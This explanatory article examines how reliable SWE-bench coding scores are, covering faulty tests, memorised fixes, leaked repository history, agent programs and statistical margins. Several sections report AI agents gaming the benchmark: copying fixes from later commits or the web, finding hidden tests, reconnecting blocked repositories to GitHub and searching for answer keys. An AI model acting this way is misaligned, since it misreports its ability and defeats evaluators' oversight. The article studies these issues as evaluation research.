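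The faults included tests that were too strict, tests so weak that they missed incomplete fixes, instructions that left out requirements, and instructions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1%. Yu, Cao and colleagues had found the same weakness when they added tests to 150 Pro tasks. Scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on Verified, so the harder tasks evidently do not have better tests.

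If every broken task were impossible to pass, the highest possible score on Pro would be between 66% and 73%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%. This calculation is even less reliable than the one for Verified, because tasks with weak tests count as broken even though they are easier to pass. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual Pro tasks either. Scale AI, which made the benchmark, does not appear to have replied publicly. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already removed Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

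### What cancels when one model is compared with its quantised copy

People comparing a model with a quantised copy, which is stored with fewer bits per number, mainly want to know the difference between their scores. An error that affects both models equally on an instance does not change that difference.

Unfair tests mostly affect the original model and its quantised copy equally. If neither can pass the 82 faulty instances, their order stays the same but the gap between their scores narrows. Suppose the original resolves 80% of the 418 fair instances and the quantised copy 75%. Their scores on all 500 would be 66.9% and 62.7%, so a gap of 5 points shrinks to 4.2. One model can still pass a faulty instance that the other fails if it guesses a hidden name correctly.

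Weak tests have little effect on the score gap between a model and its quantised copy only if the same share of each one's passing patches is wrong. Suppose the original scores 60% and the quantised copy 58%. If 20% of the passing patches are wrong in both cases, the shares of instances truly fixed are 48% and 46.4%, and the gap hardly changes. If 25% of the quantised copy's passing patches are wrong instead, it has fixed only 43.5% of instances. The true gap is then 4.5 points, while the measured gap is still 2.

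None of these studies tested a quantised copy, but the results of Yu, Cao and colleagues give some idea of what to expect. The last column of this table, calculated from each entry's two scores, shows the share of its passing patches that their added tests rejected.

| Agent program | Model | Original score | Score with added tests | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22.0% |
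| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 56.8% | 23.5% |
| live-SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 15.5% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Opus | 73.2% | 58.4% | 20.2% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.4% | 56.4% | 22.1% |
| Prometheus | GPT-5 | 74.4% | 58.4% | 21.5% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 14.8% |

In these examples, different models in the same agent program have rates within two points of each other, while the same model can have very different rates in different programs. With GPT-5, Prometheus beats OpenHands by 2.6 points on the original tests and loses by 2.8 on the stricter ones. Two copies of one model in the same agent program should therefore benefit about equally from weak tests. But even within one program, the added tests changed the gap between two models by about a point, which matters when the copies differ by only a point or two.

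A loss of quality that no test detects does not affect the score. If quantisation made a model's patches longer or less tidy but left them working, maintainers might reject more of them while the resolved rate stayed the same.

Memorisation could bias the comparison in the other direction. If the original model passes a narrow test only because it has memorised a function name from the gold patch, a quantised copy that has lost this detail will fail. The lower score would then suggest a loss of programming ability, although the copy might have fixed the bug just as well.

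## Could a model know the fix already, or look it up?

SWE-bench takes its instances from merged pull requests, so the gold patches were on the internet before any model attempted the problems. A model can therefore submit a correct patch without working it out. This is called contamination if the problem or its solution was in the training data and the model has memorized it. It is called leakage if the agent finds the solution during the test, in the repository's history or on the web. A tester can stop leakage by closing off the environment, but not contamination, because the memorized material is in the model's weights.

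### Fixes recited from memory

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. One of the 31 almost impossible instances that GPT-5.2 solved was django__django-14725, whose hidden tests use an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add it in 4.1. Memorised details like this can let a model score above the soft ceiling near 84%.

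To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the chat version of GPT-5.2 about every Verified instance. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the instance's name, issue text, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw details out of the other model and could change tactics as it went, for example by writing the opening words of the model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the instance the answer contained. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the solution away in its questions.

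Given little more than the instance's name, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for django__django-11099, which concerns user names that end in a line break. It gave both changed lines with the right file and line numbers. Its version of the issue text was less accurate, because it proposed the pattern that Django's developers eventually chose, whereas Grosse had suggested a slightly different one. The model had apparently memorized the fix more accurately than the issue text.

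Given only part of a sentence from another Django issue, GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and the exact condition that the gold patch adds. But it put the new lines too early in the method, so its patch, which OpenAI calls the exact gold patch, would reject logins that supply an email address or another custom field instead of a user name. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code below it, word for word, from an Astropy file. The gold patch deletes those lines, but they were in Astropy's code before the fix, so the quotation shows that the model knew the project's source and is weaker evidence that it knew the solution.

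OpenAI published examples without saying how many instances each model could recite, and it tested no open-weight models. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for four models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece, starting with the instance's name and a few general facts, and checked whether the model's answers contained details it had not been given. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of Verified instances, and on more than 18% it recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests. The 18% figure is stronger evidence because the 65% figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a programmer who knows Django well can often do from a description.

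### How much memory adds to a score

A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to write it without having seen it. Researchers estimate how much memory contributes by comparing the model's score on SWE-bench Verified with its score on similar problems it is less likely to have seen.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only the issue text and the project's name, and asked which file contained the bug. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of Verified instances. Some issues mention the file, but even on issues without file paths or import statements, o3's accuracy was 70% on Verified, 63% on other instances from the Full set, 50% on mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 47% on issues from other popular Python projects such as NumPy and pandas.

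The first drop may have occurred because reviewers had selected the Verified instances for clear descriptions. The drop from 63% to 50% is harder to explain that way, because reviewers had not selected either group for clear descriptions and both came from the same projects.

In a second experiment, the models saw only the code just before each place that the gold patch changes, with no description of the bug. Claude 4 Opus wrote at least one changed passage exactly as the developers had in 31.6% of Verified instances, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. A passage can be a single line, and some lines are easy to guess. Liang and colleagues did not run this experiment on newer problems, so nobody knows how many exact matches to expect if the models had not memorized the fixes.

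Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, built a system at the cloud company Nebius that keeps collecting new Python tasks from GitHub. They directly compared the scores of seven open-weight models on Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025, running each model five times on each set with the same simple agent program.

| Model | Verified | Tasks from March–April 2025 | Share of the Verified score kept |
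|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 65% |

Every model does worse on the newer tasks, but memory may not be the reason. No human reviewed these tasks one by one, and Badertdinov and colleagues warn that some may be unclear or impossible to solve from the issue alone. Harder tasks would lower every score but would not obviously change the order of the models, and the order does change at the top. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beats the December version by 4.5 points on Verified but has no lead on the newer tasks. This is consistent with the March version having seen more of the benchmark, although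 scores on the newer tasks vary enough between runs that chance could have hidden a small real lead.

More recent results raise the same doubt. The SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) highlights in red any result that may include tasks older than the model. On its 57 tasks from February 2026, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 resolved 60.9%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, resolved 54.4%. The Qwen team had found the opposite order on SWE-bench Verified, where its own model scored 71.1% and DeepSeek's 67.2%. However, the two tests used different agent programs, and the 6.5-point gap on SWE-rebench amounts to fewer than four tasks.

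Researchers can also separate memory from skill by disguising the old problems. Chen and colleagues reworded the issues, renamed the files, classes and functions in each repository, changed the order of the code and rewrote the lines around the bug without fixing it. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The disguised code behaves as before, and the researchers translated each patch back into the original names before grading it.

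DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell from 72.8% to 66.8% on the disguised version of Verified, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue had little effect. DeepSeek's model also took more than twice as many steps per instance. On one Django problem, an agent took 217 steps to reach the patch it had found in 37 steps with the original names.

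Unfamiliar names could make a repository harder to work with even for a model that had never seen the original. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's score stayed at 17.27%, or 19 tasks. This control is useful but small, because a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks. Taken at face value, the disguise experiment suggests that familiarity adds between 6 and 11 points to the scores of these three models. That familiarity includes both memory of particular fixes and general knowledge of Django and the other projects, which is also useful in real work.

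### Later history left in the containers

The SWE-bench containers were supposed to hold each project's history only up to the instance's starting commit. The benchmark's code for hiding later history left some of it accessible, so an agent that searched the repository's records could find the commit with the official fix and copy it.

Researchers at Meta reported the problem in 2025, after agents had done this. In one pytest instance, the agent wrote that later versions had fixed the bug and that it would apply the same change. The SWE-bench team described the fault as an ordinary programming mistake that had affected a tiny fraction of runs, mainly by recent models. That estimate was uncertain because the team's first search had been quick and it had no automatic way to check all the existing trajectories. The team then released new container images without the later history. In November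 2025, SWE-bench published a post on detecting cheating in leaderboard submissions, which examined how closely agents' patches resemble the gold patches.

The repair did not help people who kept using the old images. In January 2026 IQuestLab published the weights of IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with 40 billion parameters, and reported a score of 81.4% on Verified, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% and GPT-5.1 at 76.3%. That would have been remarkable for a model small enough to run on a well-equipped home computer. But readers who went through the trajectories IQuestLab had published found that the model had looked up fixes in repositories that still contained later commits. The corrected score was 76.2%, just below both closed models. Most people who discussed the case thought it was an oversight, and the error might have gone unnoticed if IQuestLab had not published the trajectories.

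SWE-bench Pro had the same weakness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which presents a cleaned successor, cites reports from 2025 and 2026 of leaking repositories in Pro.

### What happens when the tester closes the exits

The fullest measurement of leakage comes from Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. In June 2026, it had an auditor model read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, run at the highest effort setting, Max. The auditor saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch had passed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the agent had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it in 63% of the successful cases.

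In 57% of all trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In only 9% did it take the fix from the repository's history. One agent found a copy of the benchmark that showed the hidden tests and the gold patch.

Cursor then repeated the tests in a closed environment. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked internet access, except for downloads from approved package registries.

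| Benchmark | Model | Open access | Closed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5, highest effort tested | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

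A model that looks up a fix may still have been able to solve the problem itself. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points on Pro. If it had been unable to solve any of those problems itself, it would have scored about 32% with closed access, but it scored 73.0%. The agent evidently looked up fixes for many problems that it could have solved.

The effect differs so much between models that it can reverse their order. Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.6 by nearly three points on Multilingual with open access, but loses by more than four with closed access. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from open access on either benchmark. In another benchmark, however, it sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key, succeeding twice and failing 16 times, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a research nonprofit.

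Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells one of the tested models and promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative to public ones. But its own model had the largest drop on Pro, which doesn't help it sell that model. The exact numbers depend on the set-up. Cursor's images predated the SWE-bench team's repair, so agents using current images should find less in the history. The agents also tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. A closed environment also removes access to ordinary documentation, which may account for part of the drop.

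### Why agents look for the answer

Developers use reinforcement learning to train coding agents on tasks much like SWE-bench. The agent attempts a repair, hidden tests check it, and if the tests pass, training makes whatever the agent did more likely. A copied fix passes the tests just as an original one does, so if the training environments expose the fixes, the agent learns to look for them.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this in an open-weight model. The team had removed the later commits and the links to the online originals from its training repositories. As the model became more capable, it found other ways to reach them, such as reconnecting the local copy to GitHub or downloading the project again. Agents need the internet to install packages and read documentation, so the team kept access open but blocked any action that combined a repository's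 address with a tool for fetching data, and told the agent that such actions were forbidden. After that, the team inspected trajectories by hand and found practically no more copying.

*Maco-RL* (2026), a study of training on mixed tasks, reports that agents in an early run used exposed solutions in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of rewarded attempts. Models in the same project also retrieved fixes from repository history in SWE-bench Verified, a year after that leak became public.

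*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested mostly open-weight models in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly all of them still searched for one, mainly on the hardest problems, and some searched much more often than others.

### Old images and compressed copies at home

Anyone who downloaded the SWE-bench images before the repair still has the leaking versions, because stored images don't update themselves. Images built from those old copies, for example by an agent program's developer, have the same leak. Fresh images remove the later history, but a model can still look up the fix online if the container has internet access. A home user who runs the model on the same machine can usually cut off that access, since the model doesn't need an internet connection.

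Two quantised versions of one model share the same training data, so contamination raises both scores. It therefore undermines comparisons between different models more than comparisons between versions of the same model. But an instance that both versions solve from memory doesn't help show which is better at programming, and many such instances make the gap between them look smaller.

Leakage is less predictable because it depends on what each copy does during the test. Suppose the original can solve 60% of the instances itself and the compressed copy 55%. In a leaking environment, the original looks up the fix on a tenth of the remaining instances and the copy on a fifth, perhaps because it gets stuck more often. If every search succeeds, the original gains 4 points and the copy 9, so both score 64% and the real loss of 5 points is hidden. Leakage could also widen the gap, since finding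 a fix in a repository's history takes several correct steps that a model damaged by compression might get wrong. None of the studies of leakage compared quantised copies, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

The trajectories of a local run are on the user's disk, so the user can search them for retrieved fixes to see whether the two copies behaved differently. Dropping the affected instances afterwards is a poor remedy because it would remove different instances for each copy, including some that the copy might have solved without help. Rerunning both copies in a closed environment avoids this problem.

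Open-weight models have an advantage here because downloaded weights never change, so a task that developers created after the model's release cannot have been in its training data. SWE-rebench publishes such tasks with ready-made containers. There are far fewer of them than in Verified, so a single task in the February 2026 set was worth 1.8 points.

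## How much of a score comes from the agent program?

Every score from a modern SWE-bench run depends on both the model and the agent program that ran it. Running the same model in a different program can raise or lower its score by a few points, and occasionally by 30.

### What the program decides

The agent program writes the prompt, which contains the issue text and instructions such as whether to leave the test files alone. It also gives the model its tools. The smallest useful set is bash, the standard Linux command line, which lets the model search, read and edit files with ordinary commands. Some programs add separate tools for these tasks.

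The editing method can matter even for a tiny fix. In the Django instance about user names, the faulty line appears twice in the file. A search-and-replace command changes both copies at once, but a tool that only edits passages that occur once would reject the change, and the model would have to quote more of the surrounding code. A post on DEV Community about SWE-agent's design recommends checking the syntax after each edit and undoing the edit if the check fails.

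A test run can print thousands of lines, which all take up space in the context window. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that distracting text can also make a model perform worse. Agent programs therefore often shorten long outputs, and some remove or summarise old messages.

The agent program may also use a second model. The SWE-rebench team suspects that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, scored lower than expected with Claude Opus 4.5 because it handed some actions to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

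Finally, the program sets limits on steps, time or cost, and a tight limit can lower the score. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained for use in SWE-agent, on generating methods for Django, which is a different task from SWE-bench. The model scored 39.6 with a limit of 10 steps and 63.5 with a limit of 75.

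### One loop, step by step

The simplest widely used program is mini-SWE-agent, from the team behind SWE-bench. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, according to mini-swe-agent's *The minimal AI software engineering agent*. Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, explain how the loop works:

1. The program sends the model its instructions and the issue.
2. The model replies with a command, usually after some reasoning.
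3. The program extracts the command and runs it, in SWE-bench's case inside the instance's container.
4. The program adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model ends the run or reaches a limit.

The model ends a SWE-bench run by printing a fixed phrase followed by its patch, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a testing tool that copies this set-up.

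For the user-name bug, the model's first command might search the repository for "UsernameValidator". The second could print the file, the third replace `$` with `\Z`, and the fourth run the existing tests. If the model instead opened the file in an interactive editor such as vim, the command would never finish. The program would stop it after a time limit (30 seconds in the tutorial) and report this to the model, which could then try something else. If the model's reply is badly formatted, the program sends back an example of the right format. Lieret and colleagues note that weaker models need this reminder more often.

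Each command runs separately, so moving to another folder has no effect on the next command. The program also never drops old messages. This makes a trajectory easy to check, because it is exactly what the model saw, but a long run can outgrow the context window. In *Context Length Exceeded Issue*, skywalker317 reported often hitting a 128,000-token limit, although the model's developers had needed only 85,000 tokens with the full SWE-agent. The user suspected that SWE-agent's extra tools save space. Memory limits the context length on a home computer, so such a difference can determine whether a run finishes.

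### Why SWE-bench compares models with nothing but bash

The full SWE-bench leaderboard accepts any system, including those that write several patches and have a model review them. A high position may therefore reflect a good model, a good agent program or many attempts. To compare the models themselves, the SWE-bench team also runs each one in mini-SWE-agent with the same configuration, which it does not tune to raise scores.

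Even these results depend on the version of mini-SWE-agent. Version 1 reads commands from the model's text, and the team set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero where it could. Version 2 uses the models' built-in format for calling tools and does not set the temperature. The team warns that scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

Using the same prompt for every model is fair, but the comparison then does not measure the quality of developers' own programs, as Willison (2026) points out in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. It also favours models that are good at the command line. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on Verified with mini-SWE-agent, 63.2% with SWE-agent and extra tools, and 63.7% with Anthropic's own program, though other settings may have differed too. Newer models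 seem to need less help. Lieret and colleagues put the best result with their minimal design at 74%, only a few percent below highly optimised agents at the time.

### Eight models in three programs

The most detailed results for open-weight models come from the *Coding Agent Leaderboard* by Red Hat, a software company. Red Hat ran the models in Claude Code and in two open-source programs, OpenCode and Pi. According to its code repository, *Coding Agent Bench*, it served the models with vLLM, a program for running language models, and started the agents through Harbor, a framework for agent benchmarks. Each model got one attempt at each of the 500 Verified instances.

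The table lists the bits per stored number where the leaderboard or the model's name indicates them. The 16-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B uses the BF16 format, and the 8-bit version uses FP8. The last column is the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst agent programs.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 16-bit | 86.8% | 94.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 |
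| Qwen3.8-27B, 8-bit | 82.2% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 27.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 8-bit | 69.4% | 64.2% | 69.4% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4-bit | 63.2% | 54.8% | 65.0% | 10.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 8-bit | 61.2% | 60.6% | 57.4% | 3.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B, 4-bit | 47.2% | 41.0% | 49.8% | 8.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37.6% | 32.6% | 23.4% | 14.2 |
| Mistral Small 4 119B, 4-bit | 11.8% | 31.8% | 23.2% | 20.0 |

Switching agent programs changes the score of the BF16 version of Qwen3.8-27B by up to 30.8 points. Switching from BF16 to FP8 lowers the score by 0.4 points in OpenCode and 4.6 in Claude Code, and raises it by 2.8 in Pi. Comparing BF16 in Pi with FP8 in OpenCode would therefore make compression appear to improve the model by 30 points.

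No program is best for every model. Pi has the lowest scores for Qwen3.8-27B but the highest for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, just ahead of the 63.8% from Qwen Code, the Qwen team's own program. The large gaps come from particular pairs of model and program. Without the two versions of Qwen3.8-27B, the average scores are almost identical, at 48.4% for Claude Code, 48.0% for Pi and 47.5% for OpenCode.

Qwen3.8-27B does not seem to have worked properly with Pi, where it scored lower than its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. A lack of tools is very unlikely to be the reason, since Vals AI measured 86.0% for Qwen3.8-27B with mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash. The cause may be the settings or the format of the tool calls, but Red Hat gives no explanation.

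The programs' settings may also have differed. Red Hat's example commands, written for earlier models, limit the context to 196,500 tokens in OpenCode and 262,000 in Pi. The command for a fourth program, OpenClaw, turns off the model's reasoning, which may partly explain why Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored only 58.8% with it. For Claude Code, the commands assign the same local model to every role, so the program cannot use a different model for some of the work.

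### Errors that look like a loss of quality

The FP8 copy scored 4.6 points lower than the BF16 original in Claude Code, but FP8 may have little to do with the difference. Red Hat recorded execution errors on 73 of 500 instances for the FP8 copy and 12 for the original. The difference in score is 23 instances, so the 61 additional errors could account for all of it. It might also be chance, since each score comes from a single run.

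The leaderboard does not define an execution error or specify whether one always counts as a failure. If every error counted as a failure, the FP8 copy would have resolved 411 of the 427 runs without errors, or 96.3%, against 88.9% for the original. Such a large advantage for the compressed copy is hard to believe. Some runs may have ended in an error after the model had already fixed the bug, or the errors may have occurred mostly on instances that the copy would have failed anyway.

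The running times also suggest that conditions varied. In Claude Code, the FP8 copy averaged 1,659 seconds per task and the original 1,193. In Pi, the FP8 copy was faster, averaging 848 seconds to the original's 1,348. Compression alone is unlikely to slow a model down in one program and speed it up in another, so server load or run length probably differed.

### Smaller effects in other tests

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) audited 254 existing SWE-bench submissions and found gaps about as large as Red Hat's. Scores for the same model differed by up to 29.8 points between programs, while the top 30 entries on Verified were within 8.8 points of each other. But different teams submitted these results, so other settings could have varied along with the program. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI reports gaps of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking on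 Verified, and considers the program the most important choice in setting up the benchmark, especially for weaker models.

Better-controlled experiments found smaller differences. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) measured gaps of 0 to 8 points between agent programs running the same model, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. However, the tokens used per solved task varied up to 40-fold.

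*SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 tasks with three agent programs, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the program 0.3%. If about half of all attempts succeed, 0.3% means a program's average score is typically two or three percentage points from the overall average. In Red Hat's three runs of the BF16 Qwen3.8-27B, the program explained about 11% of the variance.

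These results are compatible. An average over several models can hide large effects in opposite directions, as it does for six of Red Hat's eight rows. The three models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* may also have worked well with all three programs. Models and programs that work together usually seem to score within several points of other working pairs, while a bad match can lower the score by much more.

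Even when the score stays the same, the agent program can change the running time, which matters to anyone with one graphics card. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in each of the three programs.

### How could a 27-billion-parameter model reach 94%?

Much of the score has independent support, since Vals AI measured 86.0% with mini-SWE-agent, close to Red Hat's 86.8% with Claude Code. By September 2026, the best model had reached 97.0%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on Verified because scores were so high. Like other scores above the soft ceiling near 84%, these three may partly reflect memorised fixes.

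That leaves about eight points between Vals AI's result and the 94.0% with OpenCode, which better tools could account for. An independent researcher, mrguo6221, reports a much larger gain for the older Qwen3.6-27B in FP8, from 67.8% with mini-SWE-agent to 90.0% with Claude Code connected to the model through a custom program of about 47,000 lines. The higher figure includes retries after crashes and four instances regraded with a working network connection; without these it is 88.0%. Red Hat got 69.4% for an FP8 version of the same model in ordinary Claude Code, so most of the gain must come from the custom program or other parts of the set-up. The researcher has published the patches but not the custom program's code, so outsiders cannot see what it adds.

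The agents might also have had access to the fixes. Red Hat's documentation does not say whether the containers hid later commits or blocked the internet. It includes a script for switching to Epoch AI's container images, but only to make the tests run faster. Epoch AI removes the later history when it starts a container, so its images may still include it when someone else uses them.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that the leaks in SWE-bench Pro also affected Harbor's version. CAIS repaired its own copy of the tasks and cautioned that Harbor's official images might still have the leaks. Red Hat also tested models on 96 Pro tasks from Ansible, a tool for managing computers. With OpenCode, Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. The Qwen team reports 61.7% for Qwen3.8-27B on a corrected version of Pro, although the Ansible tasks are only a small part of that benchmark.

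None of this is evidence that Qwen3.8-27B looked up any answers. The other programs may have had the same access, and if they did, access alone would not explain OpenCode's lead. Only the trajectories or a rerun in a closed environment could settle the question.

### Epoch AI's new set-up

In February 2026, Epoch AI, an outside tester, rebuilt its agent program, updated the environments and changed the token limits, then retested the most important models. It reported in its change log that performance improved significantly, although the models themselves had not changed. Epoch AI made all three changes together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. Scores from before the changes are not comparable with later ones.

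The new program is still a simple loop that gives the model bash, a text editor like Anthropic's and a patch tool like OpenAI's, because other developers often adopt these designs. After each turn it shows the model how many tokens remain. The limits are 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens that the server has already processed and stored. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit its work as it stands, but Epoch AI has seen this only in unusual cases, such as a model stuck in a loop.

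Scores still differed from the developers' figures. The blog gu-log, in *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's set-up, while OpenAI had published 76.3%. Vals AI measured 69.8% for the same model with mini-SWE-agent, much closer to Epoch AI's result. For GPT-5.2, gu-log reports 74% from Epoch AI, while Vals AI measured 75.8% and the SWE-bench team measured 72.8%. Independent testers using simple agent programs roughly agree with each other. gu-log goes too far in attributing the whole GPT-5.1 gap to the agent program, because the reasoning settings and the set of instances may also have differed.

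### Why developers use their own programs

Developers often test a model in the program they sell with it, or in one that suits it. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. CAIS compared OpenAI's program, Codex, with Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, on the public part of SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
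| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

CAIS's scores with Codex were within four points of OpenAI's figures for all three models. The two smaller models gained the most from Codex, and nano, the smallest, overtook mini. Anthropic's models matched their published scores without Anthropic's own agent program. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

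A model doesn't always score higher with its developer's own agent program. On Verified, Vals AI measured 82.6% for GPT-5.5 with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code.

Published tables sometimes compare scores from different set-ups. The Qwen team measured Qwen3.8-27B's 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro using Claude Code, a context window of 256,000 tokens and a version of the benchmark with faulty tasks corrected. It tested most of the other models in the same way, but copied Anthropic's published 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The team also set a generous time limit of eight hours per task on its private coding benchmark.

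Such figures are a poor baseline for judging a compressed copy at home. An earlier version of Red Hat's leaderboard listed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 73.4% in BF16, as measured by the Qwen team, and at 54.8% to 65.0% in a 4-bit version that Red Hat had tested. Compression may not account for the whole gap of 8 to 19 points, because the Qwen team had not published its agent program, and Red Hat's own results for the 4-bit version differ by 10 points between programs. To isolate the effect of compression, someone would have to run the BF16 version in one of Red Hat's programs with the same settings.

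## How large must a difference between two scores be?

If a model's BF16 version scores 70% and a compressed copy scores 67% with the same agent program and settings, the copy may be worse. But the original might also score 67% on a second run, and the copy might score higher on 500 other bugs. A gap is evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than the gaps chance usually produces.

### The margin around a single score

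The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the average that the same model would reach over many similar sets of problems. For a resolved rate p on n instances, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 70% on 500 instances has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points. Chance moves a score by more than 1.96 standard errors only about one time in twenty, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way, from 66% to 74%.

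When a tester subtracts one score from another, both errors matter:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For two scores near 70%, this is 2.9 points. The scores must therefore differ by nearly 6 points to be significantly different, which by convention means that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty. Smaller sets of problems need much larger gaps:

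| Instances | Margin around a score of 70% | Gap needed between two independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 points | 18.0 points |
| 100 | ±9.0 | 12.7 |
| 300 (Lite) | ±5.2 | 7.3 |
| 500 (Verified) | ±4.0 | 5.7 |
| 2,294 (Full) | ±1.9 | 2.7 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error next to every score. The usual formula for it treats the instances as a random sample from a large pool of similar problems, which is only roughly true of SWE-bench. Problems from the same project resemble each other, and Django supplies over a third of the Full set, so the formula probably understates the uncertainty about a model's ability on other code. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

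Red Hat's scores for Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code, 86.8% in BF16 and 82.2% in FP8, have standard errors of 1.5 and 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference is 2.3 points, so the 4.6-point gap is about two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Comparing instance by instance

That calculation ignores the fact that both versions worked on the same 500 instances. Suppose model A resolves 350 of them (70%) and model B resolves 335 (67%), with this overlap:

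| | B resolves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A resolves it** | 310 | 40 |
| **A fails** | 25 | 125 |

On 435 instances the models had the same result, so the whole gap comes from the other 65. If the models were equally good, each of those 65 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test checks how far the actual split is from an even one. With b for the instances that only A resolves and c for those that only B resolves:

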